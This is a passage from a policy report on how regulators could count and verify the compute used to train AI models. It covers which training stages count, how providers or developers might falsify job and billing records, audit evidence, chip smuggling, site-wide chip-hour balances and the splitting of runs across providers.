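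Excluding recalculation, as the Commission does, gives a better guide to a model's abilities but makes hardware measurements harder to use. Developers often recalculate only some of the intermediate results, so the correction can be anything from zero to a quarter of the measured total. The regulator has to know the training program's settings to choose the right correction. Counting everything would avoid that problem, but it would penalize developers with less memory by giving them a higher total for the same model.

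### Which jobs belong to a model?

A regulator with good estimates for every job a developer ran must still decide which jobs count toward the model's training compute. As a general rule, the Commission expects developers to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, in particular any that directly contributed to updating its parameters.

Synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model or an earlier version of the same model, can add a lot to the compute total. If the data are not public, the developer must count the compute used to generate them, including any data it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100.

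Meta used a version of this method to fine-tune Llama. For each prompt, the model typically generated between 10 and 30 answers, and Meta kept the one that a second model, called a reward model, scored highest. Generating a token requires a forward pass, which takes two operations per parameter, while training on it takes six. If all the answers are equally long, generating 30 of them takes ten times as much compute as training once on the one that Meta kept. A regulator who multiplied six by the number of parameters and the number of fine-tuning tokens would then miss nearly all of the compute used.

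Reinforcement learning raises the same issue, because the model's answers during training, known as rollouts, take compute to generate. The Commission's list of examples doesn't mention rollouts by name, but they contribute to the model's capabilities and are usually private data that the developer generated, so the natural reading is that they count. Erben and colleagues explicitly include them, but say they know little about how much compute developers spend on this stage, which made up a significant part of the total at DeepSeek.

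The Commission leaves several other kinds of work out of the total:

- tests of a finished or partly trained model, such as safety evaluations
- research that helps only through what the staff learned from it, and failed experiments in generating data
- the training of reward models and other auxiliary models
- the training of a parent model in distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another
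- the generation of synthetic data that anyone can obtain

Sources disagree about which computation to count. Erben and colleagues would leave out the generation of reusable synthetic data, partly because a developer that bought the same data from another company would have nothing to count. Recital 111 of the AI Act, however, lists synthetic data generation among the activities to include. The Frontier Model Forum would exclude discarded versions of a model, while Casper and colleagues would include them.

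An invented example shows how much these choices matter. A developer uses 10 million H100 chip-hours, all at 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers.

| Work | Chip-hours | FLOP | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4.0 million | 5.7 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Private synthetic data | 1.0 million | 1.4 × 10^24 | Counts | Excluded | Counts |
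| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 million | 2.1 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| An abandoned version of the model | 1.2 million | 1.7 × 10^24 | Excluded | Excluded | Counts |
| Small experiments | 2.3 million | 3.3 × 10^24 | Excluded | Excluded | Counts |
| Total counted | | | 9.3 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^25 |

The same records produce three totals, and only the largest is above the European threshold. The Commission's total would also cross it, rising to 1.1 × 10^25, if the developer had started the final run from the abandoned version's parameters instead of from scratch. The Commission requires developers to include the compute behind any existing parameters they build on. A Slurm record shows when both runs took place, but it usually doesn't show whether one continued from the other.

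Part of the work in a crashed run contributes to the final model. Developers save a copy of the model at regular intervals and return to the latest copy after a failure, so they lose only the work done since that copy. The Commission's examples don't cover this lost work, but it is small for a well-run job. Llama's lost time of every kind was less than 10%.

Distillation leaves a larger gap in the count. A developer could spend 3 × 10^25 FLOP on an unreleased large model, then use it to train a smaller one for 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The smaller model's total would include the compute used to generate its private training data with the large model, but not the compute used to train the large model. Casper and colleagues want to close this loophole by counting all upstream compute except what went into existing open resources and work done only to reduce risks to society.

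Heim and Koessler recommended in an earlier paper, also called *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), that regulators focus on the large pre-training run, partly to avoid measuring a model again after every round of fine-tuning. That was reasonable when later stages used little compute, but it fits poorly with current practice and with the state laws that count reinforcement learning. Adding the stages together can also mislead. Epoch AI points out in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* that the total becomes a worse guide to what a model can do if a FLOP spent after pre-training improves the model more than one spent during it.

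Hardware records are poorly suited to rules with many exceptions. GPU readings show how much work a chip did, but not whether it was generating answers for reinforcement learning or running a safety test. Erben and colleagues warn that a developer might have to run counted and uncounted work on separate chips to tell them apart. They therefore advise against excluding particular techniques from the count, but the Commission's final guidelines exclude several.

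Job records can help if each job has a single purpose. Casper and colleagues propose that developers submit itemized reports of the compute they used. If the report listed job numbers beside each item, a regulator could look up the chip-hours in the scheduler's database, recalculate the compute and ask about any jobs the developer left out.

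## Could an operator falsify these records without being caught?

An itemized compute report is only as reliable as the job records behind it, and the company that files the report often runs the database that holds them. The chance of catching false figures depends on who is trying to deceive the regulator. A tenant acting alone can do little to alter its provider's records. An operator can change almost anything on its own systems, but not the matching records that its customers, suppliers and bank hold. If the tenant and the operator collude, or are the same company, the regulator has to rely on other outside parties and on an account of every chip-hour at the site.

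### A tenant acting alone

Billing data are a regulator's best protection against a dishonest tenant. Heim and colleagues rate them "highly difficult or impossible for customers to alter". The data come from the provider's control system, which tenants can't log in to. The provider also has a commercial reason to guard that system, because a tenant who could reduce its recorded hours would get compute for free. The tenant has the opposite interest and checks the bill for overcharging.

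A tenant has much more control over the records it keeps. On a rented cluster, the tenant often installs Slurm, holds the password to the accounting database and controls the monitoring software on the machines. It could give a regulator an edited job history, but the bill limits how much it could hide. In the earlier example, the bill for 2,048 GPUs came to 1,474,560 chip-hours. If the tenant's job records add up to only 900,000, it has to explain the other 574,560, or 39% of the total. If the tenant says the machines were idle, the provider can check that against power readings from the server management controllers.

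The tenant's best option is to lie about what the compute is for or who is using it. It can describe a training run as inference and hope that nobody checks the telemetry. It can also rent under another name or divide the work among several providers. Each bill would then be accurate, but the regulator wouldn't know which ones to add together.

### An operator acting alone

The provider's administrators can edit its billing and job records. They sometimes have honest reasons, such as correcting a charge or repairing an orphaned job record, so an edit does not prove fraud.

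A provider that rents out chips normally has little reason to understate a customer's use, since the customer pays for it. But it might falsify records to hide its own training on chips it reports as unsold, or to keep serving a customer whose use the law restricts. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) considers a possible US rule that would cap the compute foreign cloud companies can supply to certain customers. Under such a cap, a provider would gain by reporting fewer hours than it billed.

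An operator can falsify records by altering them or leaving some out, and the two need different checks. An altered record might show a shorter run time or the wrong account. It will often conflict with other evidence, such as the tenant's copy of the invoice, an old backup, a monthly total that Slurm calculated earlier, or power readings from the same machines.

Cryptography can make altered records easier to detect. AWS's CloudTrail service, which logs activity in a customer's account, can produce an hourly file of fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from the log files. A log's fingerprint changes if anyone edits even one character. AWS signs the hourly file, so checking the logs against it will show whether the customer has altered them. But AWS holds the signing key and could sign fingerprints of a false log.

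A regulator could detect later edits to the job records by collecting the records' fingerprints itself. Every night, the operator would send a fingerprint, which is a code calculated from that day's records. The code would reveal nothing about the jobs, but if the operator later handed over an edited version of the records, that version wouldn't match the code. To deceive the regulator, the operator would have to enter false information that same day, before it knew which records the regulator would ask to see.

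Fingerprints don't reveal omitted records. If staff run a job without Slurm, the log has no entry for it but still matches its fingerprint. Deleting entries sometimes leaves a gap, because Slurm numbers jobs in order. A large gap would be worth asking about, although routine deletion and database outages also cause gaps. Jobs run outside Slurm leave no gap, so to find them a regulator needs a total from outside the log, such as the number of chips installed or the electricity the site used.

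A cloud provider could falsify its records without being caught by the audits that Avellar and Grunewald propose. The provider would gather its allocation logs, billing records and usage measurements, calculate each customer's compute in FLOP, and compare the sum of the jobs with the chip-hours it billed. It would report the results twice a year to the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau or to accredited auditors. The comparison would catch honest mistakes, and perhaps a provider that altered one database but not the other. But the provider does the calculations and keeps both sets of records, so a job missing from both would pass. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as medium, meaning that a sophisticated company could evade it. They acknowledge that most of their methods rely to some degree on documents that companies could falsify.

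### Cloud meters that customers can check

Cloud customers face a related problem because they have to trust the provider's meter. In *Verifiable Resource Accounting for Cloud Computing Services* (2011), Sekar and Maniatis argued that customers should be able to check whether their programs really consumed the resources on the bill, and whether the programs should have consumed that much under the agreed terms. For example, a provider may put two customers' programs on one machine, where they slow each other down. A program that runs longer as a result costs more, even though the meter is accurate.

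*Towards Verifiable Resource Accounting for Outsourced Computation* (Chen, Maniatis and colleagues, 2013) describes a partial solution called ALIBI. Normally, the software that divides a machine among customers also measures what each of them uses. ALIBI is a small program that runs underneath that software, measures how much processor time and memory each customer receives, and reports these amounts to the customer. Customers can use the machine's security hardware to confirm that nobody has modified ALIBI, so they have to trust only this one program instead of the provider's whole platform.

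Later systems moved the meter into protected areas of Intel processors, which the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. S-FaaS (Alder and colleagues, 2018) measures the time and memory that short cloud programs use, and it added less than 6.3% to their response time in standard tests. AccTEE (Goltzsche and colleagues, 2019) adds counting instructions to the customer's code, which reduces performance by up to 10%. Both require trust in Intel instead of the provider. They were research prototypes for ordinary processors, and no major cloud company is known to use such a meter to bill for GPUs.

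These systems would be of limited use to a regulator because they were designed to prevent overcharging. A signed reading is good evidence that a customer used at least the amount shown, but it doesn't show that nothing else ran. A developer hiding a training run won't complain about a missing reading. The regulator would need a list of every machine, a meter on each, and numbered readings so that gaps would be visible.

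### How auditors rank evidence

Financial auditors have long worked with records kept by the companies they audit. The main American standard on audit evidence is *AS 1105*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of listed companies. Under this standard, evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than evidence from internal sources alone. The international standard, ISA 500, ranks evidence in the same way. It also ranks evidence that the auditor obtains directly above evidence that arrives through the company, and original documents above copies. Internal records are more reliable if the company has effective controls over them.

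According to the PCAOB's *Evaluating Relevance and Reliability of Audit Evidence Obtained From External Sources*, getting more of the same type of evidence can't compensate for its poor quality. Four million rows from an operator's Slurm database all come from one source, which the operator controls, so the number of rows doesn't make them reliable.

The table applies this ranking to the records of a compute provider.

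| Record | Who outside the operator can confirm it | What they can confirm | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | The tenant | The hours the provider charged for | The operator's own use, which nobody pays for |
| Payment | The bank | The amount and the parties | The number of chip-hours, and any use paid for with credits |
| Chip purchase | The manufacturer, server builder or reseller | How many chips the operator bought, and of what type | Where the chips are now |
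| Electricity bill | The utility | The site's total energy use | Which chips used it, and for what |
| Scheduler database | Usually nobody | Nothing | Whether the jobs are genuine and the list is complete |

The scheduler database is the most detailed of these records and the one an auditor would rank least reliable. Records from outsiders are more reliable, but they describe money, hardware or energy instead of jobs. A regulator therefore has to use the outside records to set limits on what the job records could truthfully contain.

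Electricity bills show how well this can work. Nvidia rates an eight-GPU H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts. If an operator deleted the record of a 30-day job on 256 such servers, the electricity would still appear on the bill:

256 servers × 10.2 kilowatts × 720 hours ≈ 1.9 million kilowatt-hours

A site with 20,000 H100s would use about 18.4 million kilowatt-hours in a month if all its servers ran at full power, so the missing job would account for a tenth of the total. At a site with 100,000 H100s, it would account for about 2%, and a warm month could raise the cooling load by more than that. These figures overstate the difference the missing job would make, because idle servers also use some power.

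Manufacturers' sales records are the best starting point for counting chips, but they can be hard to assemble. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia sells chips both directly and through server builders, distributors and many small resellers. A chip may also have failed or changed hands since the sale. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a central registry of chips and a simple test of whether owners still have them. The US government would pick serial numbers at random, and the owners would have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or other American office. Data centers already replace broken chips, so removing a few more should not be very hard. An owner who had sold the chips abroad would have trouble meeting the deadline.

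Outside evidence is also less reliable if the operator handles it first. A recent addition to the American standard applies when a company gives its auditor electronic information that it received from someone else. The auditor must understand where the information came from and evaluate whether it is reliable (explained in PCAOB, 2025). An electricity bill that an operator downloads and forwards would fall into this category, so a regulator should get the bill directly from the utility if it can.

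Auditors are right to seek outside confirmation of a company's records, but it can fail if they get the contact details from the company itself. This happened at Peregrine Financial Group, an American futures broker that later collapsed. Its founder, Russell Wasendorf, stole more than $200 million from customers over nearly 20 years and covered the losses with forged bank statements. When auditors began writing to the bank to confirm the balances, Wasendorf opened a post office box and printed its address on the forged statements as the bank's own. He received the auditors' letters there, filled in the false balances, forged a bank officer's signature and mailed the forms back. The fraud ended in July 2012, as the industry's regulatory body was moving to an electronic system that contacted banks directly.

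### When the operator and the tenant collude

Collusion between the provider and its tenant removes the most useful outside check on their records. If the provider understates the hours and the tenant confirms the false figure, their invoices will agree. Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" when the provider and developer are one firm or close partners, because both profit from rapid progress in AI. If they are one firm, there may be no invoice to check.

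The colluding companies still have to keep their other records consistent. To hide a month's rental of 2,048 GPUs at $2 per chip-hour, a provider would have to leave about $2.9 million out of its accounts or misdescribe it, which could also mislead its auditors, investors and tax authorities. This is easier if the provider pays with credits or takes shares in the developer, since little or no cash changes hands. The chip maker and the utility would still hold accurate records unless they joined the scheme.

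Heim and colleagues recommend extra reporting and outside scrutiny for such partnerships. They also suggest spot checks, a registry of chip sales, a whistleblower scheme and possibly licenses for compute providers. Experience with ordinary fraud supports the whistleblower scheme. In 2024, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) reported on 1,921 cases of people defrauding the organizations they worked for. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of those tips came from employees. Internal audits uncovered 14% and external audits 3%.

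These percentages may not carry over to AI companies. The ACFE's sample includes only discovered frauds in which the employer was the victim. An AI developer that hid a training run would be breaking the law for its own benefit, and its staff might own shares that would lose value if they spoke up. But a large training run needs many engineers, and the developer would have to ask a good number of them to stay quiet. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices.

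In a recent criminal case, a seller's employees allegedly colluded with a buyer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarizes a March 2026 indictment of three men linked to the American server maker Super Micro: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from the manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, and that the conspirators sent many of them to China without the required licenses. False documents allegedly named the Southeast Asian company as the final user.

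According to the indictment, the defendants deceived the manufacturer's compliance staff by staging thousands of non-working replica servers in place of real ones that had already gone to China. The conspirators allegedly kept some replicas in a warehouse during the manufacturer's August 2025 audit and used some again for a US Commerce Department inspection. Prosecutors say surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing for that inspection by using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. The indictment also accuses Sun of making false statements to a Commerce Department officer, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

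Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. Sentencing is due in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is set for March 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). Chang had not appeared in court by October. The charges against both remain allegations. Super Micro is not a defendant. An investigation led by the company's board found no evidence that its current senior managers knew of the scheme (Gerut, 2026).

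If the allegations are true, an outside confirmation of the sales would have been accurate, because the Southeast Asian company really had bought the servers, but still misleading. Gerut also reports that an earlier internal review, in 2024, examined 11 export transactions and found no diversion, although prosecutors say the scheme was under way by then.

Electricity and job records would not have exposed the replicas either, because the servers were supposedly in storage, where they would use no power and run no jobs. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should test whether equipment works and check its labels for tampering. They also want inspectors to check the identity of everyone present, since one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Because serial numbers can be forged, they suggest a stronger test in which an inspector switches on a chip and has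 it prove its identity cryptographically.

### Balancing a whole site's chip-hours

Once a regulator has a reliable count of a site's chips, it can check whether the operator has explained all of their time:

remainder = installed chip-hours − declared use − idle time − downtime

This calculation can reveal omitted jobs because it starts from the hardware instead of the job log. The figures below are for an imaginary site with 100,000 H100s over one year.

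| | Chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Installed | 876.0 million | 100% |
| Declared jobs | 744.6 million | 85% |
| Idle time | 61.3 million | 7% |
| Downtime | 26.3 million | 3% |
| Remainder | 43.8 million | 5% |

A 5% remainder may come from nothing worse than sloppy records, but at this site it could contain a very large training run. At the H100's 16-bit peak rate and 35% utilization:

43.8 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion FLOP/s × 0.35 ≈ 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP

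That is more than five times the European threshold of 10^25. The same percentage is much less worrying at a smaller site over a shorter period.

| Site and period | Total at 35% utilization (FLOP) | 5% remainder (FLOP) | Remainder needed for 10^25 FLOP | Remainder needed for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 H100s, 90 days | 5.4 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 19% | More than the site's total |
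| 100,000 H100s, one year | 1.1 × 10^27 | 5.5 × 10^25 | 0.9% | 9% |

Fairly rough records would be enough to rule out a hidden run above the European threshold at the smaller site, but at the larger one the regulator would have to account for more than 99% of all chip-hours. A hidden run might also be more efficient than assumed. With 8-bit numbers, the remaining 5% of the larger site's chip-hours could produce about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the American threshold.

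Nuclear inspectors have a similar difficulty. They compare the plutonium that enters a plant with the amount that leaves and the amount still inside, and measurement errors always leave some difference. Japan built its Rokkasho plant to separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year. An error of 1% would come to 80 kilograms, and the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. The agency therefore also uses cameras, seals and inspections.

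The operator supplies most of the numbers in the chip-hour balance and could hide a run in any of the categories. If the regulator can't check the idle time and downtime at the larger site, the unverified share rises from 5% to 15%, which is enough for 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Power readings can help check idle time and downtime, but declared jobs are harder to test. Adding 5% to the reported length of every job would shrink the remainder by about 37 million chip-hours.

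### Two proposals for verifying the balance

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, says inspectors must check both that declared uses are described truthfully and that no undeclared use took place. The second check requires them to account for the chips in known data centers and also to look for hidden data centers, which accounting at known sites cannot reveal.

One proposed method uses power meters and similar sensors outside the chips to estimate the site's total compute. Inspectors would rerun parts of the declared jobs on a separate, physically secure cluster to see whether they produced the claimed results, then check whether the verified jobs added up to the estimated total. An operator that added false jobs to its declaration would have to get them past the rerun test.

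Inspectors would not need to repeat much of the work. If 5% of the declared chip-hours were false, a random sample of 59 one-hour segments would have a 95% chance of including at least one false one:

1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95

If each segment came from a job on 2,048 GPUs, the whole sample would take about 121,000 chip-hours, or less than 0.02% of the declared use at the larger site. But this assumes a false segment would always fail when inspectors repeated it.

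Baker and colleagues expect people to be able to get around checks based on chips and sensors until research makes substantial progress. One unsolved problem they list is how to detect code and data designed to pass a check that reruns only part of the computation. Their method also needs suitable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures for the servers, and a cluster that both sides trust with the developer's code and data.

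Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a system in which each data center would keep a registry of what its chips did and let inspectors verify the entries. The operator would then have to show that too few unverified chip-hours remained for a prohibited training run, so inspectors wouldn't have to find a hidden run themselves.

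Inspectors could check job records by rerunning parts of the jobs. They could also use power and other readings to judge what kind of work the chips were doing, but Scher and Thiergart think this would be difficult if a government were trying to cheat. Temporary access to the operator's code would help, because inspectors could run known jobs on the site's machines and see what readings those jobs produced.

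Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but only a slow connection to everything else. The slow connection can carry the text that a finished model sends to users, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. If inspectors confirmed the limit, unexplained hours on those chips would matter less, because the chips could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think data centers could impose the limit with minor changes to existing technology, and that inspectors wouldn't need to see any code.

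They still consider the overall task difficult. They call a computing site that both sides trust "a tall order" and expect other methods to become less reliable as developers get better at training models with less compute or across many small sites. Most of the methods in their report need years of research, but physical access can sometimes replace missing technology, and inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately.

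Both papers assume that the operator is a government with large resources that wants to cheat on a treaty. A domestic regulator usually deals with a company that buys its chips and electricity from others and employs people who can report it. That regulator could learn a good deal from a balance too weak to verify a treaty, if it gets the chip count and energy figures from someone other than the operator.

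## How much AI compute do these records cover?

A chip-hour balance covers a single site, but a threshold applies to all the compute a developer used for a model. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates providers' billing and usage data as ready for regulators to use today, with two main gaps. The data leave out clusters that companies run for themselves, and nobody adds up the figures across providers. How much those gaps matter depends on who owns the world's AI chips and who uses them.

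### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI has the most detailed public estimates of AI compute. It measures compute in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak rate for 8-bit numbers. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google owned about a quarter of the total.

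Epoch AI infers these ownership figures from chip makers' revenue, analysts' estimates and the capacity of known data centers, not from usage records (Epoch AI's *Methodology*). In April 2026, Epoch found that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from its category for other owners, which had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100 equivalents, or 5% (Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026)).

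Who owns a chip also doesn't determine whether there is a bill for its use. A big cloud company rents some of its chips to outsiders, gives some to its own AI laboratory and uses the rest for products such as search and advertising. Only the rentals produce an invoice that an outsider pays. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calls the relative size of the three uses "quite unclear".

Google has disclosed a little more than most. Its finance chief said that Google Cloud took about half of the company's machine-learning compute in 2025. That half includes compute for Google's own Gemini models, which business customers use without renting chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Gemini's share of the cloud half at 35%, with a 90% interval of 20% to 61%. That leaves about a third of Google's working chips (between a fifth and two fifths) for the rest of its cloud business.

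*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that customers could rent about 9 million of the world's 20 million H100 equivalents. This figure excludes Chinese purchases, chips owned by companies without a cloud business, and chips that American frontier developers use. Adding back the roughly 3 million that OpenAI and Anthropic rent gives 12 million, or 60% of the total. Billing records probably cover less than that, because some rentable chips may be running their owners' products instead.

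The table gives estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) for the five American developers with the most compute at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Compute (million H100 equivalents) | 90% interval | Main source of chips | Outsider with a record of the hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | The providers |
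| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google | None |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented from Amazon and Google | The providers |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta, with a few rented | None for Meta's own chips |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Its own data centers | None |

The intervals come from simulations that combine many uncertain inputs, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) acknowledges some guesswork in them. The middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million chips, or 38% of the 16 million assumed to be running. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta rented about 3 million of those 6.1 million, so outside companies had billing records for roughly half of the compute the five developers used.

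All of these shares will date quickly, since new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI.

### Developers that rent

OpenAI's cloud providers know which machines they allocated to it and for how long, although the bill for a long lease may show only a capacity figure. Microsoft, one of these providers, is also a large shareholder in OpenAI, so its records are less independent than those of a provider with no stake.

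Without those records, outsiders have to estimate compute from power capacity and spending. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-center capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 1.74 million H100 equivalents. Reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gives a similar estimate of 1.64 million. The two methods agree less closely for the end of 2024, when the spending estimate is 506,000, about a third higher than the power estimate of 384,000.

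The evidence on Anthropic is more contradictory. In a memo to investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch suggests several explanations, including growth late in the year, cheaper chips and a difference in accounting. Usage exports from Amazon and Google could probably settle the question quickly, but a regulator would need both.

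Anthropic has since added CoreWeave and SpaceX as suppliers. In 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center with about 300,000 H100 equivalents that xAI had built for its own use. Epoch AI puts the cost of the deal, which also includes part of a second site, at up to $15 billion a year. Before the deal, only the owner had usage records for Colossus 1. Now SpaceX and Anthropic both have reason to count the hours used on the same chips.

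### Developers that use their own or a parent's chips

No outside company bills Google DeepMind for its training. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported $16.8 billion in expenses for "Alphabet-level activities" in 2025. These consist mainly of shared AI research but also include staff, legal and charitable costs, so the total is a poor measure of compute. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, knows how many it shipped (roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI), but only Google can say how they were used.

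Meta owned about 2.3 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and Nvidia and AMD can confirm the sales. But Meta also uses AI chips to choose posts and advertisements for its users. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI laboratory uses 33% to 81% of the working chips. Meta's internal job records could narrow that range, but no outsider has a copy. Records held outside Meta will become more useful as Meta starts using the capacity it has agreed to rent from Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius, for perhaps $7 billion to $8 billion a year in total.

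SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval in the table because most of its chips were at two large sites that outsiders can study. That precision applies only to capacity. Outside investors who own part of some of its data centers also have a reason to check that the chips exist, but not to check what the chips compute.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, both owns and rents computing hardware. Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reports that the company was considering capital spending of up to $70 billion in 2026, much of it on data centers and other AI infrastructure. Trivium China's *ByteDance taps cloud loophole to access Nvidia chips* (2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance was also assembling more than $2.5 billion of Nvidia systems outside China through Aolani Cloud, a Singaporean provider. The Carnegie Endowment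 (2026) finds that ByteDance and Alibaba seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented chips in Southeast Asia. If so, providers in third countries hold the best independent records of some leading Chinese training runs.

### What replaces the invoice in a private cluster

Heim and colleagues want a company's supply of compute to itself to count as provision of compute. Even under that legal definition, there would still be no customer with a reason to check the bill, so a regulator would have to rely on the records the company keeps about its own property.

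| Record | What it shows | Who else has matching evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier invoices and shipping papers | Number and type of chips, delivery dates | Sellers, carriers, customs |
| Asset register | Servers owned, cost, date put into service, often serial number and location | Financial auditors, usually for a sample |
| Depreciation | The cost of the servers, spread over their expected life | Financial auditors |
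| Colocation contract | Space and power rented in someone else's building | The landlord |
| Internal charges | Compute charged to each team | Nobody |
| Scheduler logs | Jobs, machines and times | Nobody |

Depreciation shows that a company still counts the servers as its own, but the amount doesn't change with use. If 256 servers cost $300,000 each and the company expects them to last five years, it records $1.28 million in depreciation every month, whether the chips are training a model or switched off.

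A colocation contract is more helpful because the landlord measures power. At 10.2 kilowatts each, those 256 servers need about 2.6 megawatts. A company that rents 10 megawatts and declares only 256 servers should have to explain how it uses the rest.

Internal charges are the closest substitute for an invoice. Many companies bill each team's budget for the compute it uses, and a manager who is overcharged will probably complain. But the finance department can choose how to calculate the charges. Suppose a cluster supplies 1,474,560 chip-hours in a month, and its teams use 1.2 million. If the department divides the whole cost among the teams in proportion to use, a team that used 600,000 chip-hours pays for 737,280. A regulator who treated the charge as a measure of use would overestimate the team's use by 23%.

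Owners of controlled chips may not even have basic inventories of them. Avellar and Grunewald point out that American export rules generally don't require these owners to keep inventory logs, although foreign data centers in one approval program must keep them and report twice a year. The US government has export filings, but these show total past shipments rather than what is at a site now.

### Chips that the records miss

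Smuggled chips are the clearest gap in these records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world's AI compute but roughly a third of China's. Epoch combined an estimate based on chips that reportedly left legitimate supply chains with one based on sales on the Chinese gray market. The largest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected, and Epoch assumes that investigators and journalists have found between 10% and 80% of all smuggling.

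At 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers, 660,000 H100s could perform about 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, or twenty times the American threshold. The chips are spread among many buyers, so most are probably in clusters too small for a frontier run. Their operators may keep good Slurm records, but they have strong reasons not to show those records to a foreign regulator.

Comparing two parties' records can reveal missing chips. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Epoch AI also cites press reports that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has publicly established where the other 50,000 went.

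Legal rentals to foreign customers are even harder to count. King estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents of American compute, and thinks the number is probably near the bottom of that range. The upper figure assumes that they rent everything available. Cloud companies could presumably narrow the range from their own customer records, but King knew of none that had reported their total to the public or the US government by May 2026.

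ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates of all the compute available to China, including rented and smuggled chips. Adding up the supply gives about 2.7 million H100 equivalents, and estimating the needs of Chinese AI companies gives 2.8 million. The agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, because the second figure is based largely on guesses.

Small providers matter less individually because a company with 2,000 GPUs can't host a frontier run that needs 38,000. But nineteen such companies could together supply enough chips, and a regulator that collects records only from the largest providers would see none of the work.

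Coverage also shrinks over time as records are deleted. A frontier training run typically lasts about 100 days, but Prometheus keeps data for only 15 days by default, so most of the activity data would be gone before the run ended. An investigation that started late might recover nearly all the chip-hours from bills but almost nothing about what the chips were doing.

### Why no single provider sees the total

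Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP without reaching the American threshold at any one provider. It rents from six providers in turn, using 2 × 10^25 FLOP at each before copying the partly trained model to the next. All six bills are accurate, but each shows only a fifth of the threshold.

A provider normally cannot know what its customer rents elsewhere. Using several suppliers is not suspicious, since OpenAI and Anthropic both do it because no single company can provide enough chips. Compute structuring and ordinary purchasing can therefore leave the same records.

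Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that providers could probably detect it. They consider runs split over time, runs split among providers that work in parallel, and training disguised as other work. Their method needs five conditions:

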